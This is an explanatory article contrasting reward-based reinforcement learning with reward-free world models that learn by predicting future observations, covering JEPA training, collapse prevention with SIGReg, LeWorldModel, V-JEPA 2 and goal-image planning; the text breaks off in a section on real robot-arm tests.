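# Learning by predicting future observations as an alternative to reward-based reinforcement learning

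## How does learning from prediction differ from learning from reward?

Reinforcement learning is the best-known way to make a machine learn to act. The machine tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. A different approach trains the machine to predict what it will observe next, without giving it a goal during training. When the machine later has to act, it receives a goal and picks the actions whose predicted results come closest to that goal. Engineers have worked with both ideas for decades and have often combined them, which is one reason people confuse them.

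### Learning from reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the standard terms in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is always a single number. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. So does the reward calculation, even if it happens on the robot's own computer, because the reward defines the task.

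In the simplest version of this picture, the agent sees the full state of the environment, meaning everything about the past that affects the future. Real machines rarely see the full state. A single camera frame, for example, does not show what is behind a door or how fast a ball is moving. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore distinguishes the state from the observation, which is what the agent receives from its surroundings at one moment. The policy, which is the agent's rule for acting, turns the task and the observations and actions so far into a probability for each possible next action.

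Designers choose the rewards. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a robot in a maze might get −1 for every step until it escapes. The agent should not simply grab the largest reward within reach, because a good move now can ruin the position later. What it maximises is the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

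Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 the agent maximises only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

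The formula reflects a strong claim that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If this is right, a goal given to a predictive system might be only a reward under another name, though researchers disagree about this.

Reinforcement learning methods are either model-free or model-based. Model-free methods learn a policy directly from experience, or learn the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. Model-based methods also use a model that predicts what the environment will do, either to compare actions before taking them or to generate extra training experience. Reward defines success in both, so a system can make many predictions and still be trained by reward.

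### Learning from prediction

Self-supervised learning takes its training signal from the data. The training program hides part of a recording from the model, has the model predict the hidden part, and measures how far off the prediction was. No person has to label anything. For an agent, the recording consists of what it observed, what it did, and what it observed next, and the hidden part is the next observation. Zhu gives the usual training objective, which amounts to minimising this loss:

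L = −Σ log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the history up to step t, aₜ is the action, oₜ₊₁ is the observation that followed, and p is the probability the model gave that observation beforehand. A step adds nothing to the loss if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Models that output a single prediction instead of probabilities usually minimise a simpler measure of distance, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the observation. In both cases, training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction error.

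This loss does not include reward. Actions are only inputs, and the loss does not favour one over another, so the recordings can come from a skilled driver, an unskilled robot or a program choosing actions at random. A version without aₜ can learn from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than recordings that include actions.

A prediction error also shows the learner what the right answer was, whereas a reward only scores what the agent did, without showing what would have scored better. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* describes work from 1990 in which two of Schmidhuber's students trained a small network to behave like a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The only guidance was a "pain" signal whenever the output was wrong. The network found an acceptable solution within a million time steps in 20 of 30 runs. Training the same kind of network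 by showing it the correct outputs took far less time. Schmidhuber's explanation was that a teacher shows the network which direction to change in, whereas a network that learns from pain has to discover it.

### A corridor of ten cells

For example, suppose an agent starts in the first cell of a ten-cell corridor and steps left or right with equal probability. If it steps left from the first cell, it hits the wall and stays where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the tenth cell and 0 for every other step.

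Let Tₖ be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from cell k to cell k + 1 for the first time. The agent succeeds on half of its attempts from the first cell, so T₁ = 2. From any later cell, it either moves right at once or moves left and must return before trying again. That gives Tₖ = 1 + ½(Tₖ₋₁ + Tₖ), or Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ + 2. The nine crossings therefore take 2, 4, 6, …, 18 steps on average, for a total of 90.

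So an agent that learns only from reward takes 90 steps, on average, to reach its first nonzero reward. If its value estimates all start at zero, they stay at zero until then. When the reward arrives, a simple method that passes value back one step at a time raises only the estimate for the ninth cell. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, for walking straight to the end and less than 0.0001 for a 90-step walk, but the agent needs many more trips before its estimates reflect this difference.

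A predictor gets 90 errors to learn from on the same walk. There are only 18 facts to learn, one for each of the two actions in nine cells, so most of the later errors will be zero. But an agent has to step right from each of those nine cells to reach the tenth, so a model that records what followed each action contains the whole route by the end of the first walk.

The predictive model still has no goal, because the prediction loss treats the step into the tenth cell the same as the step into the fourth. Once someone adds a goal, the same model can be used to reach either cell without further training, whereas a policy trained to reach the end would walk through the fourth cell without stopping.

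Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* tested Dyna, a design in which an agent learns a policy from reward while also learning a model that predicts what each action leads to. The task was a maze on a 6-by-9 grid. The agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and it stayed in place when it hit a wall. Between real steps, the agent practised on steps simulated by the model. Without simulated steps, each trip through the maze added only one step to what the policy had learned. With 100 simulated steps for each real one, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

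The model let the agent learn much more from one reward, but it did not replace the reward or make the agent adaptable by itself. When Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, one version of Dyna earned almost no more reward, although it kept using its model. Two other versions, with a different rule for learning values, found the new path about 800 steps later. The maze was also small enough for the program to store every location in a table, which a robot with a camera cannot do.

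### Where the reward enters

Researchers call many different things world models, but the common core is a learned model that predicts how the surroundings will change, usually given the system's actions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, found the term applied to compact predictors for planning, video generators and learned practice environments. Their own definition requires a world model to predict or evaluate how the world changes when a robot intervenes, and it excludes policies, reward models and value functions taken alone. Zhu's definition is broader and includes any learned representation that captures some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Neither definition specifies whether reward was used in training, which is what matters for a comparison with reinforcement learning.

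Dreamer and MuZero are model-based reinforcement learning systems that use both prediction and reward. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images, compresses each image into a short list of numbers, predicts how those numbers will change, and improves a policy on imagined sequences. Zhu points out that this imagined practice needs its own reward signal. Dreamer gets it from a part of the model that has learned to predict the rewards the agent actually received. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, trains its model to predict rewards, values and good moves, but does not train it to reproduce the board or the screen.

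Reward-free world models learn from observations and actions alone and are given a goal afterwards. LeWorldModel, a recent example, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so it predicts a compressed description of the next observation instead of the observation itself. To choose actions, a planner searches for a sequence whose predicted outcome is close to the description of the goal.

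Some predictors never act, such as a model that learns to continue videos, or a language model that is trained only to predict text and whose output isn't connected to anything. Such a model has no record of which action caused which change, so it averages over whatever the people or machines in its data did. If it were trained on the random walk in the corridor with the actions left out, it would learn that the fifth cell leads to the fourth half the time and to the sixth half the time. That prediction is accurate, but it doesn't show how to get to the sixth cell.

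These differences limit what any single result can show. Dreamer's success is evidence that prediction helps an agent learn from reward, but not that an agent could do without reward. Similarly, if a video model predicts falling objects well, that shows it has some knowledge of physics, but not that it could use this knowledge to catch them.

### From two networks to a cake

Researchers have combined a predictor with a separate decision-maker since at least 1990, when Schmidhuber proposed using two neural networks. The model network predicted all of the agent's inputs and was trained to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual inputs. The controller chose the actions and was trained to bring its "pain" and "pleasure" inputs as close as possible to fixed desired values. The model helped train the controller by estimating how a small change in an action would change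 the pain that followed, which the environment itself does not reveal.

In one variant of Schmidhuber's system, the model learned first, from random interactions, and the controller began learning only after the model's training had ended. That order resembles today's reward-free methods, except that Schmidhuber's model also learned to predict pain and pleasure. In the other variant, both networks learned at once. He warned that they could deadlock if the controller settled on one action, because the model would then never learn what the other actions lead to. One of his remedies was to give the controller extra reward wherever the model's predictions failed, an early form of what researchers now call intrinsic reward. Learned models were also a weak point. In his students' pole-balancing test, in which the controller had to infer speeds from positions, the best results came from replacing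 the learned model with the exact equations of motion.

The term "world model" caught on much later. Wang and colleagues credit this to David Ha and Schmidhuber, who in 2018 trained policies inside environments generated by a compact predictive model. That model learned without reward, which was used only to train the small controller that chose the actions.

The best-known argument for putting prediction first compares kinds of learning to parts of a cake, based on how much information each gets from a training example. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun (2022) estimated that self-supervised learning, the sponge, gets millions of bits per example, because the model predicts large parts of its input, such as the next frames of a video. Supervised learning, in which people provide the right answers, is the icing, with 10 to 10,000 bits. Pure reinforcement learning is the cherry, with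 a few bits for some examples.

The corridor shows the same gap on a small scale. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, while naming one of ten cells takes about 3.3. Replacing the cell number with a camera image makes the gap far larger. But LeCun's figures measure how much the model has to predict, which is a poor guide to how useful the predictions are. Most of the bits in a video of a street describe leaves, shadows and the texture of the road. In his slides, LeCun objects to models that must predict every detail, and he proposed JEPA as a way to leave out the irrelevant ones, so the figure of millions of bits overstates what a JEPA model has to learn from each example. A reward carries few bits, but they identify the tenth cell as the one that matters, which a model can't learn from observation alone. LeCun kept a role for reward too, since one of the two uses he listed for self-supervised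 learning was to prepare a model for later supervised or reinforcement learning.

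## How does a system learn a world model by predicting its next observation?

A world model can learn by predicting the next observation itself, such as the colour of every pixel in the next camera frame or the next word of a text. Alternatively, it can predict only a latent state, as a JEPA does, which is the short list of numbers it compresses that observation into.

*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), sorts the many variants into six kinds of representation, including pixels, discrete tokens and joint embeddings. For training, the main difference is where the correct answer comes from. A pixel predictor is trained to match the recording, which it cannot change, while a JEPA is trained to match a latent state that it also produces. This lets the JEPA leave out useless detail, but it also makes the training much easier to get wrong.

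### The case against predicting pixels

Predicting the next word works well because a language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the model can give "left" and "right" 50% each. A video model can't list every possible next frame. If it has to output a single frame, and training minimises the squared error, its best output is the average of the possible frames. For a pixel that will be white (1) if the ball goes left and black (0) if it goes right, a prediction of p has an expected squared error of ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is lowest at p = ½. The model therefore draws a grey, half-visible ball in each position, which matches neither possible frame.

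In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) illustrated this blur with two papers from 2016 and concluded that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on data that is high-dimensional, continuous and noisy. His older objection, that such models must predict every detail, applies even when the predictions are sharp. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the path of a moving object, which a model can predict, with the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes how a pixel predictor has to use part of its network's capacity for texture and lighting that may not matter for any decision.

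Video generators have largely solved the problem of blur. A model can avoid averaging possible futures if it takes a random input and learns to produce one sharp future for each value of that input, as diffusion models do. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a world that a user can move around in. It runs at 24 frames per second in 720p resolution and stays consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*, it generates each frame from the earlier ones, using details from up to a minute before.

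The argument against predicting every detail still holds, mostly because doing so takes so much computation. A 720p frame contains about 2.8 million numbers, so Genie 3 outputs about 66 million numbers per second. LeWorldModel describes a whole frame with 192 numbers. A planner that compares hundreds of action sequences with a video generator would have to generate hundreds of videos for each decision. Assran and colleagues suspect that this computational burden is why earlier work on video generators for robots mostly measured how realistic the videos looked, and not how well a robot could plan with them. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) write in *Joint‑Embedding vs Reconstruction* that both designs have compelling advantages and that practitioners lack clear guidelines for choosing between them.

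Predicting latent states does not remove uncertainty either. If the direction of the ball matters, a JEPA that outputs a single prediction must either drop the direction from its latent state or predict a point between the two outcomes. *VJEPA* (2026) instead predicts a probability distribution over future latent states. It also proves that, under standard conditions, an agent can choose optimal actions without reconstructing the image if the latent state holds enough information about the future. It is harder to show that training produces such a state.

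### Why latent prediction collapses

A JEPA has an encoder, which turns an observation into a latent state, and a predictor, which estimates the latent state of another observation. Training reduces the distance between this estimate and the latent state that the encoder produces for that observation.

If the encoder outputs zeros for every observation, the predictor can also output zeros, and the error is exactly zero. In the ten-cell corridor, all ten cells would then get the same latent state, and a planner would measure every cell as equally close to the goal. Training can reach this solution gradually, because partial steps towards it also reduce the error. For example, shrinking every latent state to a tenth of its size cuts the squared error to a hundredth, although the predictions are no better than before.

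*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the latent states still differ but occupy only a few dimensions. For example, a model might use 192 numbers per frame but store the same fact in all of them. Pixel prediction avoids complete collapse because a model can't reconstruct different frames from the same latent state.

### Preventing collapse

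The simplest remedy is to freeze the encoder. DINO-WM, a world model for robot planning, trains only the predictor. Its encoder comes from DINOv2, an image model pretrained on more than a hundred million pictures. The prediction targets therefore stay fixed during training, as pixels would, but the predictor can only use what DINOv2 encodes. DINO-WM also keeps a separate token for each patch of the image, which makes planning slow. LeWorldModel uses about 200 times fewer tokens per observation.

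Another remedy keeps two copies of the encoder. The main copy learns normally, while the target copy, which supplies the correct answers, follows it slowly:

θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ

Here θ stands for the weights of the main encoder, θ̄ for those of the target encoder, and m is a number just below 1. With m = 0.999, the target encoder's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the main encoder's at each step. The program also blocks the prediction error from adjusting the target encoder directly (a stop-gradient). Training can then improve the prediction, but it can make the target encoder's output easier to predict only through the slow copying.

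This often works in practice, but a constant output would still give zero error, so the loss does not rule out collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not generally minimise a well-defined objective. Engineers therefore can't rely on a falling loss as a sign that training is going well.

Variance and covariance penalties act directly on the latent states. The variance penalty applies when a latent dimension's standard deviation across a batch of observations falls below 1. A collapsed encoder has a standard deviation of 0 in every dimension, so it receives the full penalty in each. The covariance penalty applies when two dimensions rise and fall together, which discourages the model from storing the same information in several dimensions. PLDM, an earlier JEPA for planning, combined penalties like these with others in a loss with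 seven terms and six adjustable weights. When Maes and colleagues trained PLDM for comparison, they searched 256 configurations of those weights, and several terms of the loss still moved erratically during training.

Penalties on variance and covariance also allow some bad distributions. Suppose a latent state has two numbers. The first, x, follows a standard bell curve, and the second is either x or −x, with equal probability. Both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0, which satisfies both penalties. But every point lies on one of two crossing lines, leaving the rest of the plane empty.

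SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced, compares the whole shape of the distribution with an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so the program draws random directions, projects all the latent states onto each one, and checks whether the results follow a standard bell curve. Cramér and Wold proved a theorem which implies that a cloud that passes in every direction must be the target Gaussian. In the example of the crossing lines, projection onto the diagonal gives (x + y)/√2, where y is the second number. Half of the points land exactly on zero, so the cloud clearly fails the test.

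For each direction, SIGReg uses a normality test from 1983 called the Epps–Pulley test:

T = ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt

Here φ(t) is the average of e^(ith) over the projected numbers h, which describes their distribution by its frequencies. Its value for a standard bell curve is e^(−t²/2), and w(t) is a weight that makes extreme frequencies count less. If the encoder outputs only zeros, φ(t) is 1 everywhere, while the bell curve's value is 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2, so T is large. Balestriero and LeCun chose this test because its gradients stay bounded. Tests based on skewness and higher moments can miss differences from a bell curve if they use only a few moments, and they become unstable if they use many.

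The method needs little computation because it draws new random directions at each training step. In experiments, 16 redrawn directions worked better than thousands of fixed ones.

They chose the Gaussian because nobody knows in advance what the latent states will be used for. If one feature varies much less than the others, a simple predictor trained later will tend to give it too little weight. They proved that, for a fixed total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises a standard measure of this kind of error for two common families of predictors. This makes it a good default for unknown tasks, and choosing it doesn't assume that the world is Gaussian.

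### LeWorldModel step by step

LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues released in March 2026, combines next-state prediction with SIGReg and needs none of the other remedies. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program takes 128 short clips from recordings of an agent acting. Each clip has four frames of 224 × 224 pixels and the actions between them, with five actions from one frame to the next.
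2. The encoder, a small vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, turns each frame oₜ into a latent state zₜ of 192 numbers. A colour frame holds 150,528 numbers, so this is a 784-fold reduction.
3. The predictor, a transformer with about 10 million parameters, takes the latent states so far and the actions aₜ and estimates the next latent state, ẑₜ₊₁. It has no access to later frames.
4. The program measures the squared distance between each estimate and the latent state that the encoder produced for the real next frame.
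5. It projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and runs the SIGReg test.
6. It adds the two results and adjusts all 15 million parameters together to reduce the sum.

The loss is

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

where Z is the set of latent states in the batch and λ is a weight, normally 0.1. The number of directions makes little difference, so λ is the only setting that engineers need to tune. Training takes a few hours on one GPU.

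Two design details matter for this to work. The transformer's last layer normalises its output, which prevents SIGReg from reshaping the distribution, so Maes and colleagues added a small projection layer after it. They also set the action inputs to have no effect at first, which lets the predictor learn to use them gradually.

The LeWorldModel paper tested what the latent states contained by training probes, small models that try to predict a known quantity from a latent state. In Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the correlation between a linear probe's output and the true value was 0.97 for the agent's position, 0.99 for the block's position and 0.90 for the block's angle. PLDM scored lower on all three, and DINO-WM scored higher. In a harder task with a robot arm and a cube, a linear probe on LeWorldModel's latent states reached a correlation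 of only 0.10 for the speed of the arm's joints, and no method encoded the cube's orientation well. A second network, trained afterwards, could redraw the scene from the 192 numbers in a latent state, although the loss did not include reconstruction.

Two-Room, the simplest environment, was the only one in which both PLDM and DINO-WM beat LeWorldModel. The task is to move a dot from one room to another through a door. LeWorldModel reached the goal in 87% of trials, compared with 97% for PLDM and 100% for DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg caused the lower score, because an encoder can't easily spread two-dimensional positions into a 192-dimensional Gaussian cloud. But they found that probes recovered the dot's position from LeWorldModel as accurately as from PLDM, which suggests that the problem is in the predictor or the planner.

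*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. LeWorldModel predicts one step ahead, so to look further it has to feed its own predictions back in, and the errors accumulate. Gao and Xu trained a version that predicts the latent state after one, two, three or more actions directly from the same starting frame, and compared each prediction with the real outcome. This version kept SIGReg and reached 98% in Two-Room. Changing the predictor should not have helped this much if the Gaussian target had been the main problem.

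LeWorldModel's loss is reward-free, but its data isn't necessarily. The recordings for Push-T came from experts. Those for Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, came from a policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning method. Maes and colleagues require only that the recordings cover the environment well enough, not that they show good behaviour. But in these cases, experts who already knew the task or a policy trained on its reward determined which parts of the environment the model would learn about.

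### Learning from a million hours of video

Ordinary video is much more plentiful than recordings that include actions, so Assran and colleagues trained Meta's V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained an encoder of up to 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, without action data.

The program divides each clip into blocks two frames long and 16 pixels wide and high, then hides some of them. The encoder processes the visible blocks, and the predictor uses the encoder's output and the positions of the hidden blocks to estimate their latent states. A slowly updated target encoder processes the full clip to produce the target states. The loss is the sum of absolute differences between the estimated and target states. Because the hidden blocks can lie anywhere in the clip, this stage teaches the model to fill gaps in space and time as well as to predict the future.

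The collection contained 22 million samples, but the hours of video are a poor guide to what the model learned from. YouTube clips came to 1.6 million hours before filtering but made up only 19% of the training samples. A million still images made up 25%, and Something-Something v2, a set of 168 hours of people handling objects, made up 6%. The loss needed no labels, but people still chose what the model trained on. Assran and colleagues filtered the YouTube clips to resemble four smaller datasets, all of which also supplied tests for the model, although the researchers kept the test videos out of the training data. Filtering improved average accuracy by 1.4 points in one comparison.

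Average accuracy on six recognition tasks also rose by 1.0 point when the training set grew from 2 million to 22 million videos, by 1.5 points with a larger encoder, and by 0.8 points with longer training. Adding longer, higher-resolution clips brought accuracy to 88.2%, 4.0 points above the starting model.

This encoder can't yet predict the result of an action. In the second stage, the researchers froze it and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video with recorded movements. Like LeWorldModel's predictor, it estimates the latent state of the next frame from earlier frames and actions. The main practical advantage of this approach is that the second stage needs far less video than the first, which used at least 16,000 times as much.

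### Predicting at several timescales

LeWorldModel uses one description of the world for all purposes, but the details that matter for predicting the next half-second are often useless for predicting the next minute. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by training a stack of up to four JEPAs.

The lowest level is LeWorldModel. The second level takes every other latent state from the first, passes it through its own small encoder, and predicts the next one, so each of its steps covers two first-level steps. Each step covers four first-level steps at the third level and eight at the fourth. Each higher level merges the actions that happen during its longer step. Every level has its own prediction loss and SIGReg term, and the levels train together, so errors at the top also adjust the encoders below.

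The higher levels learn what to leave out, because an encoder can reduce its error by dropping whatever can't be predicted over that level's timescale. Zhang and colleagues used probes to find out what was lost. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, the robot's position remained easy to read at all four levels, but its leg pose became harder to read at each higher level. The legs swing back and forth many times while the body moves a short distance, so their pose several steps ahead is hard to predict.

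In FourRoom, a distracting dot moves smoothly but sometimes jumps to a random place. The higher levels gradually lost the distractor's position but kept the position of the dot the agent controls. For example, if the distractor had a 5% chance of jumping at each step, it would stay predictable 95% of the time over one step but only 66% of the time over eight.

The higher levels discarded little in Push-T or the cube task. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly each part of an environment changed and compared the fastest with the slowest. Where the fastest changed less than twice as quickly as the slowest, as in Push-T and the cube task, the second level kept nearly everything. The gap was larger in AntMaze, FourRoom and a simulated humanoid. This fits the explanation, since a longer timescale can't separate things that change at similar speeds. But it is a correlation across a handful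 of environments that differ in many other ways. Changing only the speed of one object within a single environment would be a better test.

The same tendency caused a failure on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change between recordings. Without an extra term in the loss, the encoder stored the background and left out the robot arm. SIGReg did not prevent this because the encoder can give each video its own constant latent state, which makes prediction within the video perfect, and still satisfy SIGReg if those states form a Gaussian cloud across thousands of videos. Differences between recordings accounted for 75% of the variance in the latent states on DROID but only 28% in the cube task, where the scene hardly changes.

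The remedy was to add an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains another small network to work out the action from two consecutive latent states:

L_idm = ‖I(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖² / d

Here I is the small network and d is the number of values in an action. A latent state that describes only the background doesn't show how the arm moved, so the encoder has to keep information about the arm. Before this change, the plans scored no better than leaving the robot still.

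This failure weakens part of LeCun's case for JEPA, his claim that JEPAs can ignore details that are irrelevant or unpredictable. Training on prediction alone removes only the unpredictable ones. For example, it does not remove a wall behind a robot, which is predictable but irrelevant to most tasks. On DROID, training also needed the recorded actions to determine which details were relevant, but it did not need a reward.

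### When does training recover the true state?

Probes show that a model has kept certain quantities in certain environments. Mathematicians have tried to prove the stronger claim that any model that minimises the loss must have recovered the true state of the world.

The prediction loss alone doesn't determine the distances between latent states, even when collapse is ruled out. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that if a model predicts perfectly, stretching, shearing or rotating its latent states and adjusting the predictor to match still gives zero error. Two equally good models might therefore disagree about how far apart two situations are, which matters for a planner that measures its progress by distance.

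Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that a Gaussian target can remove most of this freedom. In their setting, the world has N hidden variables, such as positions and colours, and an unknown process turns them into images. The variables z follow a standard Gaussian and change a little between one observation and the next:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

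Here η is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the two states are. The encoder has to give the two observations similar latent states while keeping the overall distribution Gaussian. The theorem is that the best possible encoder recovers the true variables exactly, except for a possible rotation or reflection.

The proof depends on how quickly different functions of a variable change. Any function of a Gaussian variable splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has a correlation of ρ between the two observations, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ = 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. An encoder that transforms a variable nonlinearly mixes in some of the less correlated parts and makes its two latent states less similar, so the loss is lowest when the encoder is linear. With this ρ, the loss for a variable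 rises from 0.2 to 0.29 if half of the variance of its encoding is quadratic.

In simulations that met these assumptions, a linear formula recovered more than 99.9% of the variance of the true variables, even when there were 2,048. Klindt and colleagues then trained an encoder on images of the two-jointed Reacher arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, the encoder recovered up to 95% of the variance. When they used recordings of a trained policy instead, the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the latent states. A policy with a goal visits some positions far more often than others, and its joints change at different rates. Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data with near-random movement. Recordings of skilled behaviour may cover the useful situations better, but they don't meet the assumptions of the proof.

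They also proved that the Gaussian is the only distribution with this guarantee among worlds of the kind they studied. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) showed that this uniqueness does not extend to variables that lie on curved spaces, such as viewing directions, which are points on a sphere. If the directions and the training target are both spread evenly over a sphere, the best encoder again recovers the true state up to a rotation or reflection. A target with the wrong shape distorts the latent states, so a designer has to know something about the hidden variables before training to choose the right one.

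The remaining rotation does not affect a planner that uses only distances, because rotation leaves distances unchanged, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to read one variable from one number. For example, a 45° rotation turns position and colour into their sum and difference, each divided by √2, so neither number represents position alone. *DSReg* (2026) adds that no criterion based only on the distribution of the latent states can undo this mixing. Using actions might, because *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that a JEPA that takes actions into account can, under certain assumptions, recover each underlying variable separately, though possibly in a different order and on a different scale.

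These theorems do not yet cover most systems that act. Klindt and colleagues' proof is about LeJEPA, which has no predictor and no actions. Adding a predictor made almost no difference in one of their experiments, but they have no proof for the flexible kind that LeWorldModel uses. The proof also assumes that the latent state has one dimension for each hidden variable. With fewer dimensions, their encoders recovered some variables well and the rest poorly. It is an open question which variables an encoder keeps, though DROID suggests that it can keep the wrong ones.

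The proofs also assume that each observation contains enough information for a perfect encoder to recover the whole state, but a single camera frame rarely does. A model that acts from camera images therefore needs memory as well as a good encoder.

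## How does such a system choose actions without having been trained on reward?

Someone has to give the system a goal, usually an image of the desired result, such as a photograph of a cup in its new place. A planner then uses the trained world model to search for actions whose predicted result resembles that image, without changing the model's weights.

### From a goal image to an action

LeWorldModel chooses its actions as follows:

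1. The encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal image into latent states.
2. The planner proposes many action sequences, at first at random.
3. For each sequence, the predictor estimates the latent state after the first action, uses that estimate to predict the state after the next action, and continues to the end. Engineers call this a rollout.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between its final predicted latent state and the goal's latent state.
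5. The planner proposes new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence. The camera then takes a new frame, and the process starts again.

The score in step 4 is the goal cost:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

Here H is the horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead, ẑ_H is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan, and z_g is the latent state of the goal. Only the predicted ending counts, so the planner rates two plans with the same predicted ending equally, even if one takes a more dangerous route.

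For example, suppose latent states have only two numbers and the goal is (4, 0). The model predicts that plan A will end at (3, 1), plan B at (1, 0) and plan C at (4, 3). The costs are:

- A: (3 − 4)² + (1 − 0)² = 2
- B: (1 − 4)² + (0 − 0)² = 9
- C: (4 − 4)² + (3 − 0)² = 9

The planner chooses A, although the system may never have tried any of these plans before.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that plan C will end at (4, 1). The cost of C falls to 1, so the planner chooses C. When the robot carries out the plan, the robot ends at (4, 3), a squared distance of 9 from the goal, whereas A would have brought it to within 2. Such mistakes do not average out, because the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost among many, which makes it more likely to pick one whose error makes it look better than it is.

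The best plan also depends on what the two numbers represent. If the first is the position of a block and the second is the brightness of the room, C is the best plan even without the mistake, because it puts the block exactly where it should be. But the goal cost gives both numbers the same weight. A goal image nearly always includes details the person doesn't care about, and the planner picks actions to match every detail the encoder kept.

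### The cross-entropy method

An action usually consists of several continuous numbers, so a planner can't try every sequence of actions. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the results of a robot's actions, both use the cross-entropy method. The planner draws random plans from a bell curve, keeps the ones that score best, moves and narrows the curve to fit them, and then draws new plans from it. In Gao and Xu's tests of LeWorldModel, each round drew 300 plans and kept 30.

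Suppose a plan is a single number, the distance an arm moves, and the goal is 2 units away. The search starts with a distribution that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and draws −1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.6. The squared distances to the goal are 10.24, 5.76, 2.89, 1.21 and 0.16. If the planner keeps the best two, the new distribution has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so the movements drawn in the next round tend to be much closer to 2.

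The search can also narrow too soon. In this example, fewer than 2% of the next round's plans would be 2 or longer. Drawing more plans and keeping more of them reduces this risk, but each additional plan drawn requires another model rollout.

The cross-entropy method needs only the costs, so it works with any model. If the model is a neural network, the planner can also calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost, and adjust the whole plan to lower it. H-JEPA plans this way, by gradient descent. Gradient descent makes better use of each rollout, but it can get stuck at a plan that no small change improves.

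### Replanning after a few actions

Model predictive control carries out only the beginning of each plan, then plans again from a new observation. If a robot carried out a whole plan without taking a new camera frame, any error in the model's predictions would go uncorrected. The method is much older than neural world models, and Maes and colleagues cite a 1978 paper on its use in industrial processes. V-JEPA 2-AC carries out one action before planning again, and H-JEPA carries out ten.

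In the example above, a robot that has begun the mistaken plan C soon gets a new frame showing where it really is. The next search starts from there, so the robot can abandon the rest of plan C. But this only helps if the robot can still undo the damage, which it can't if it has already pushed a cup off the table. Replanning also doesn't correct the model, so the same wrong prediction can lead to another bad plan.

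### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested this kind of planning on Franka robot arms in two laboratories. They had trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video of the same type of arm, taken from about 23,000 recordings of both successful and failed attempts. They used no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded. Neither laboratory appeared in the recordings, and the team collected no new training data there.

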